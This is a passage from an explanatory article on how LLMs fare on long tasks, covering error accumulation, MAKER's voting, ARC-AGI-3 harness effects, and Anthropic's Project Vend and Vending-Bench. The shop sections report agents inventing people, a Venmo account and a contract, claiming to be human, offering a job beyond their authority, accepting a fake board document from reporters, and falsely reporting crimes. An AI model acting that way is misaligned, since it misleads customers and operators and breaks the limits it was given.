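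Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that p^n fits real results poorly. They propose that a model pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant tokens, that these small errors add up over the text, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy a has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. For q = 2, it reduces to

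a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. Suppose accuracy is 50% at 100 steps. With independent errors, it would be 71% at 50 steps and 25% at 200. Raju and Netrapalli's formula gives 94% and 16%, so accuracy stays high for longer and then drops more steeply.

They tested the formula on eight kinds of task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not work, and told the model how to find the disk to move at each step. Accuracy collapsed much as it had in Apple's test, and the formula fitted the curve. The formula failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt made the model add digit by digit. The good fit supports the idea that errors accumulate, but does not establish how, because a version of the formula with a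 different assumption about this fitted about equally well.

### A model's own mistakes as input

Sinha, Arun and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

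Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over errors don't explain the decline. The cause might be the growing length of the text, or the model's earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely.

To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the models' past answers to include a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect. The smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone had some effect. But the more errors the history contained, the worse every non-reasoning model did, including the largest. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It probably happens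 because these models first learned to continue text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another one.

When Qwen3 models wrote a reasoning trace before each answer, the effect disappeared, and their accuracy on turn 100 hardly changed even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. The traces also did not refer back to them, and deleting the old history helped models that did not reason. Asking those models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

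Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six without reasoning, while R1 managed over 100 with it. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176, or about one error in 10,000 steps. But numbers can be added in any order, whereas each Hanoi move depends on the one before it.

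### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) described MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning, and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

MAKER uses separate model calls for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and must return the next move and the resulting position. No call includes the long history, so neither its length nor old mistakes in it can affect the answer. In tests before the full run, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased.

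For each move, the system collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3 (the lead MAKER used), the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the whole run has about a 99.9% chance of success. With k = 2, that chance falls to about 35%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need few extra votes.

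The system also discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The researchers had noticed that the model's reasoning had often gone wrong when it produced such answers. Once an answer passed about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from around one in a thousand to around one in ten. Voting works only if the errors differ or are rare, so discarding these answers mattered most on the few moves where the model tended to repeat the same mistake, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

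MAKER shows that an LLM can complete a long series of easy steps if something corrects the errors along the way, as the proof checker did for long mathematical arguments. It shows much less about planning, because the researchers supplied the strategy and decided how to split up the task.

### Moves that voting cannot fix

Voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If a model gets a certain move right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead reduces its chance of choosing the right move to about 23%.

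Pushkin and Abbé (*LEAD*, 2026) found moves like this in Checker Jumping. They gave models the best strategy and asked for one move per call. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move for up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, most moves were almost free of errors, but on the larger boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved none of the puzzles with 15 checkers of each colour but 96% of those with 16, although the larger puzzle takes 288 moves instead of 255. The number of moves alone therefore cannot explain the failures. The difficult moves also varied from model to model, so they may not be difficult in themselves.

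LEAD fixes this by giving the model slightly more context. When the votes for a move disagree, it has the model write out the next eight moves, which may show that the first one leads to a dead end. It also uses predictions made from the previous position. With these changes, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, and o4-mini's success rate with 13 rose from zero to 76%. So a model can do worse when its context includes a long history full of errors, but also when it includes nothing about the steps before or after the current one.

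*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a later experiment in which a model worked through MD5, a procedure that turns data into a short digital fingerprint, in a 196-step series of dependent tool calls. Almost any slip in this calculation is easy to detect. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by repeating individual operations and comparing the answers. Without correction, a 196-step run with 99% accuracy per step would succeed only about 14% of the time.

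Agents at work rarely have such an exact check. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a missing filter or a wrong ID early in a task can affect everything built on it, while the agent patches individual problems and never rechecks the original assumption, so the final result can be consistent but wrong. Agents can still complete much longer tasks than before. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) cites measurements by the research organisation METR showing that the length of tasks agents can complete doubled about every seven months, and recently about every four. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out that METR measures whole tasks by how long they take a person, not the risk of error on each trivial step.

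### With pen and paper

Apple did not test people on the puzzles, so it is only a judgement that a careful person who knew the method would make fewer mistakes than the models did. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Thinking AI isn't so smart after all, Apple study finds*, Marcus has pointed out that most people can't solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks either.

Such a person would probably draw the three pegs after every move. The next move would depend only on the latest drawing, much as each call in MAKER depends only on the current position. A large disk on top of a small one would be easy to see, and the person could cross out the move and return to the last correct drawing. The person could also check that the smallest disk moves on every second turn, as it has to. Sinha and colleagues add that people usually get better at a task as they repeat it, whereas the non-reasoning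 models they tested got worse.

Apple required the answer to be a bare list of moves, each giving a disk and two pegs. The models could track the disks' positions in their reasoning traces, but the format did not require it. A person writing out 1,023 such moves without drawing the pegs would probably make mistakes too.

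## Learning an unexplained game: ARC-AGI-3

In the Tower of Hanoi, a model knows the rules and has to apply them many times without a mistake. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small computer games, comes without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests and competitions for AI systems, launched it on 25 March 2026. The best model at the time scored 0.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Models improved a great deal in those months, but part of the early failure came from the harness.

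### Games without instructions

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a 64-by-64 grid, with each cell in one of 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though a game may use only some of these controls. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. A model receives the grid as text, with a prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The only sign of progress is reaching the next level.

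The developers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. A player needs only basic ideas about the world, for example that objects persist and collide, that one shape can enclose another, and that some things pursue goals. The first level is easy and introduces the controls. Later levels combine what the player has learned.

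ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps the last 55 fully private for its competition. The public games are easier and were never meant to measure progress. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which set it came from.

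Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, without instructions and with one attempt each. They received a fee for the session and five dollars for every game they solved. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten people completed every level.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI later estimated from the published gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

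### Scoring by the number of actions

The score depends on how many actions the player uses, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline, for example the third of five. If h is that person's number of actions and a is the agent's, the agent's score for the level is

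S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions. An agent that needs 25 has a ratio of 0.8 and scores 64%. With 40 actions it scores 25%, and with 100 it scores 4%. Official runs stop an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so about 4% is the lowest score for a completed level. An agent that never completes the level scores zero.

Capping the ratio at 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the average. The printed formula squares the capped ratio, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the report's text gives the maximum as 115%.

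Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which total 15. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

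Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trying everything to see what works. The two best entries in a 2025 trial competition, played on three hidden games, did roughly that. The winner, which scored 12.58%, was a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the screen. Only actions in the game count toward the score, so a model can reason at any length before each one. According to OpenAI, though, models aren't told how ARC Prize will score them, so they have no particular reason to use fewer actions.

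At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. An agent that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored 6.7%. These models must have failed most of the introductory levels or used far more actions on them than people did.

### What 160 replays showed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) reports on 160 replays of the public games, which show each action next to what the model wrote when it chose that action. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private set, and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. The researchers wrote down a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three kinds of failure.

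The most common error was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game code-named cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture in the corner. By step 4, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified that one key rotated the bucket, and by step 6 it had observed another key apply the paint. It never worked out how to use the two together to copy the target, and it scored 0% on the game.

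Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about key combinations, for Breakout, the arcade game in which a bouncing ball knocks out bricks, and also scored 0%. Models mistook other games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, and wasted actions testing things that matter only in those familiar games. They made a similar mistake on the car wash question, which they answered as if it were about any other short trip.

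The third failure is harder to spot because it begins with a success. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the wrong theory that a click teleported the active character. The level could be completed despite this mistake, but the second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus turned its theory into a rule that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game. A wrong theory is harder to spot than a single slip in a long calculation because every later action can be consistent with it.

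The two models also differed. In ar25, a game with mirrored movement, Opus recognised the mirroring almost immediately. GPT-5.5 mentioned it too, but kept reconsidering what sort of game it was playing, suggesting Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. According to ARC Prize, Opus settled on wrong theories too confidently, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any theory.

A model's written reasoning can omit things that influenced it, so these diagnoses are most convincing where the model's actions match the text, as they did when Opus clicked on one target after another. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is a little weaker because it comes from a different run than the official score. The model's reasoning was not visible in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a special mode that asked for more explicit descriptions.

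### A player that forgets its reasoning after every move

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, also did badly, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved an open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, and had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. Pokémon is much better documented than any ARC-AGI-3 game, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the gap was large. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what OpenAI's researchers found in the model's attempts.

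After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. On the next turn, the model could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and observations behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every move.

The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 full frames. If the same limit applied in the May replays, the start of ka59 would have begun to drop out of Opus 4.7's history soon after it reached the second level.

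OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol again with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. The first retains the model's reasoning from one action to the next. The second uses compaction instead of cutting off old moves. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard.

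The model's parameters hadn't changed, and neither setting contains any information about the games. The 13.3% therefore measures how well GPT-5.6 Sol learns an unfamiliar game when it loses most of its thinking at every step, a condition no human tester faced, so it can't show how well the model is able to learn one. OpenAI had found a failure of performance that the score made look like a lack of competence.

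This also casts doubt on part of the May diagnosis. GPT-5.5 may have kept reconsidering what sort of game it was playing because it couldn't commit to a theory, or because its earlier theory was no longer in its context. The replays don't show which explanation is right. But forgetting doesn't explain Opus 4.7's failure in ka59, which happened because the model carried its theory over to the second level and stuck to it.

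OpenAI gives a score only for both settings together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The experiment also used the public games. Even with retained reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored well below the baseline and about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

The original harness is also partly defensible, because its prompt told the model that its entire reply would be carried to the next turn. A person with a failing memory and the same information would probably write down the rules discovered so far and the theories already ruled out. A model that writes only brief notes is making its own mistake, though this doesn't matter to a user whose software retains the reasoning.

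### Why ARC Prize wanted a plain harness

ARC Prize deliberately chose a simple harness. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, the benchmark is meant to measure what a model can do in a situation nobody prepared it for. A developer who knows the games can build much of the solution into the harness, and the score then reflects the developer's intelligence as well as the model's. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

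In a less extreme case, researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model search its own history by writing Python code. They developed it on three public games without seeing the others. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without it. The tr87 result shows that the model could read the grid and use the controls well enough to win. ARC Prize took the bp35 result as evidence that a harness designed around some games may not help with others.

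By the summer, several groups had built harnesses that did very well on the public games. The most ambitious had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 99% for a combination of two Claude models in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score, which raises the result somewhat. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol with a simpler design, in which the agent saved working code for 22 of the 25 games.

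A program that predicts the next frame is a good remedy for the failures in the replays. In ka59, for example, the rule that clicking teleports the character would have produced wrong predictions, and the harness would have forced the model to revise it. But all these scores come from public games, which anyone can study in advance. One entrant in the ARC-AGI-3 competition told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the leaderboard.

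OpenAI's two settings are different because they are general features that any customer can use. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, rules out harnesses custom-made for it but allows general settings that are available to everyone. He acknowledges that testing each company's model with different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

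The comparison in that headline is also misleading because the two scores come from different sets of games. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games in July, about four times the previous record. OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol might well have scored lower on the semi-private set. The Decoder also says ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered, which would make the official scores hard to compare fairly too.

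ARC Prize now tests models in two ways, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own system to preserve reasoning between moves and compact long histories.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with both harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

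| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning helped a lot, and the runs with the most reasoning were the cheapest because the model needed fewer actions. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". A plausible explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning needs a lot of new reasoning to work out the game again before each move, while a model that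 still has its earlier reasoning doesn't.

The 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, though reports, including TNW's own first one, soon compared them as a measure of progress. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a very large improvement. Memory alone can't explain it, since both models had to rely on their notes.

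Astra's notes were unusually good. ARC Prize reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. One note, from the game s5i5, begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1". It records the level, the direction a central hub points and the lengths of the moving parts. The model also listed which control performs which operation. A few dozen characters like these can replace a frame of 4,096 cells, keeping only what matters for the next move. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the example and calls the ability impressive, but asks how robust it is.

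According to Research & Development World, Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels it completed in the run with maximum effort and the Provider Adapter, and it needed 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The human median includes only people who completed the level. Like them, Astra was playing each game for the first time, and its total includes the actions it spent finding out how the game worked.

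A model may have practised on similar games before the test, and its score can't show how much. ARC Prize believes that developers' training data had covered its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own number codes for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt had not mentioned them. A company could also generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The semi-private games differ from the public ones by design, which makes such practice less useful.

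Even so, the result is strong evidence that LLMs can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it. It doesn't show how far the skill extends. According to Research & Development World, ARC Prize cautions that its games are bounded and deterministic: the same action in the same position always has the same effect, and there is always a way to win. In office work, the same action may have different effects at different times, and some tasks may be impossible.

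### The results at the end of 2026

In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so the model must have completed every level of every game. It may not have matched human efficiency on every level, because extra efficiency on one level can make up for a shortfall on another. GPT-6 Astra, listed at 99.95%, had probably completed every level too, because failing just the last level of a single game would have lowered its score by about half a percentage point.

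ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competitions on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports them along with scores for leading models on the Standard harness, and these change the picture considerably:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

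ARC Prize's table doesn't list the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably the adapter, because the score is so far above the model's Standard result.

Which model scores higher depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 is about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra when the models have to rely on their own notes, and about two points behind when the developer's system preserves their reasoning. For someone choosing a model for an agent, the more useful result is the one from the harness most like the agent's own. Most commercial products are closer to the harness that preserves reasoning, but an agent that takes over another agent's work, or resumes its own after a week, may have only notes to work from.

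With the adapter, the four models now score within three points of each other, so ARC-AGI-3 is no longer useful for comparing them in that setting. ARC Prize plans to launch a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

The competition is harder in one respect, because entrants must make their systems public and run them offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent that scores 100%, and nobody has won that prize. Tufa Labs came first with 72.56%, according to Faisal. That is far higher than any commercial model scored in the spring, though the competition uses different hidden games from the model tests.

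Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another strong entry, which reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. This leaderboard is the running ranking of entries, not a score on the 25 public games. The entry used an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder compressed to run on a single graphics processor for nine hours. The agent tests each idea about a game with a short series of actions. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files, which remain available when its context window fills up and it has to start a new one.

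## Running a small shop: Project Vend and Vending-Bench

An agent running a shop, unlike one playing an ARC-AGI-3 game, has to deal with customers who try to talk it into lower prices. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because the agent sold goods below cost and offered a discount to nearly all its customers. Later versions did much better, and by late 2026 the best models could run a simulated vending machine for a year without breaking down.

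### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. According to the instructions excerpted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent owned the business, was to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. It could search the web, talk to customers on Slack, and keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, acted as the wholesaler.

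The agent did some of the work well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It began taking pre-orders after a customer suggested the idea. It also refused when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances.

### Selling at a loss

Anthropic did not have a person run the same shop, so we can't be certain that a novice shopkeeper would have avoided the agent's mistakes, but most of them look easy to avoid. For example, one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online in the US. The agent could have made $85 before delivery costs, but it only said it would keep the request in mind.

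Another employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others soon wanted metal cubes too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, and sold them for less than it had paid. One large purchase of cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. The agent also sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where it was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, increasing Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95.

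Customers talked the agent into issuing many discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. If a shop buys a snack for $2 and lists it at $2.50, that discount turns a profit of 50 cents into a loss of about 12 cents. When an employee questioned the policy, the agent called this "an excellent point" and later announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

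For a time it also told customers to pay into an account on Venmo, a payment app, that it had made up.

### The blue blazer

On 31 March the agent described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home in the cartoon. The next morning it said it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

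Employees objected that an LLM can't wear clothes, and the agent sent many emails to Anthropic's security staff. The agent then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting, also invented, where security told it that somebody had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. After that it went back to running the shop.

Anthropic does not know what triggered this or why it ended. The setup was somewhat deceptive, since the agent's instructions mentioned email but it was actually using Slack. However, the same instructions called it "a digital agent", so it had enough information to reject the claim.

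### Better tools and a lenient manager

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a more successful business, with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. This time the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Its inventory system always showed what the agent had paid for each item. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

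Anthropic credits much of the improvement to requiring the agent to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive. It set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop more than a discount would have. Some nights the two agents messaged each other until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks Cash had many of the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper because both ran on the same underlying model.

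It also made an arithmetic error. In one message it put the target at $15,000, revenue so far at $2,649.20 and the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

A third agent, which designed T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, was more useful. Many of its products made a decent profit, and the shopkeeper could concentrate on food and drink.

### What customers could still get away with

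Employees gradually lost interest in asking for discounts and tried other tricks. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one of them claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The agent accepted this. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", the agent announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to step in.

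When someone reported shoplifting, the agent offered them a job as a security guard at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the pay was well below California's minimum wage. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Few novice shopkeepers would know that law, so this is a weaker example of a simple error.

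Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the setups from both phases. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At one point they produced a fake document in which the company's board suspended the chief executive's powers. Cash accepted the document after discussing it with the shopkeeper, and everything became free.

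### The simulated version

A real shop runs only once, so nobody can tell whether a bad month was typical. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had already introduced a simulated shop that can be run repeatedly. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine. It looks for suppliers online and orders by email, while a second agent stocks the machine and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a program calculates each day's sales from the prices, product range, weather and time of year.

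A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus its unsold stock, valued at the wholesale price. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no previous knowledge of the task played for five hours.

| Player | Average final value | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped | Average day on which memory filled up |
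|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | still selling at the end, day 67 | not applicable |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
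| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more than the person on average, but it finished above its starting value in only three of its five runs, and in the worst run it sold nothing. o3-mini made less than half as much as Claude on average but finished above its starting value in four of five runs. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, which is plausible but can't be shown by their single run.

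### An order that had not arrived yet

Many breakdowns began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived because it was their delivery date. On the morning of the date given in the supplier's email, it asked for the goods to be put in the machine. They sometimes arrived later in the day, so the request produced an error. The agent only had to wait or check the stock again to fix this.

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead concluded that the system had failed and announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, the agent reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It replied to every further prompt that the business was dead, although it still had $476.

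Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock only once, before a delivery arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping its money. It wrote every day, shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50, a total it had added up correctly. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote that it would move on to the next day but never called the tool that does so, and it could not call any tools for about 1,300 messages.

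Models rarely recovered. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early, but hundreds of messages later it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

### Was the memory full?

The harness showed the agent only the most recent 30,000 tokens, though the agent could save notes outside this limit. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the 30,000-token window filled and the day sales stopped. They conclude that growing input alone can't explain the agents' decline.

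The correlation is weak evidence for this, because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro. The other eight rows of the table give a correlation of about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, which suggests they come from a single run. But the higher figure doesn't prove that a full memory causes breakdowns either, because a model that uses few messages per day will get through more days both before its memory fills and before it breaks down.

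On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000. A full memory therefore doesn't trigger a breakdown by itself. Forgetting could still contribute, since the harness discards old messages once the memory is full, but it can't easily explain the misread deliveries, which involved recent emails.

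The agents' own messages may have made matters worse, as earlier mistakes did in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues. Once an agent has sent twenty emails about a crime, its history makes another such email likely. This is a guess, because Backlund and Petersson did not test it by editing the history.

### A full year in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends each run to a simulated year and scores agents only on their bank balance at the end. It also adds problems from the company's real machines, such as suppliers that overcharge or close down, late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The agents have better tools for notes and reminders. Among the models listed in September, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 second with $11,182. The best models used their tools at a steady rate all year, and Andon Labs saw no sign of the decline that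 had affected every model in the first version.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds results of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Sol cost $104 per run and Astra cost $810, so the two models' results differ by less than $400 once these costs are subtracted.

No one has measured a human score on the new version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result. A novice would presumably earn much less.

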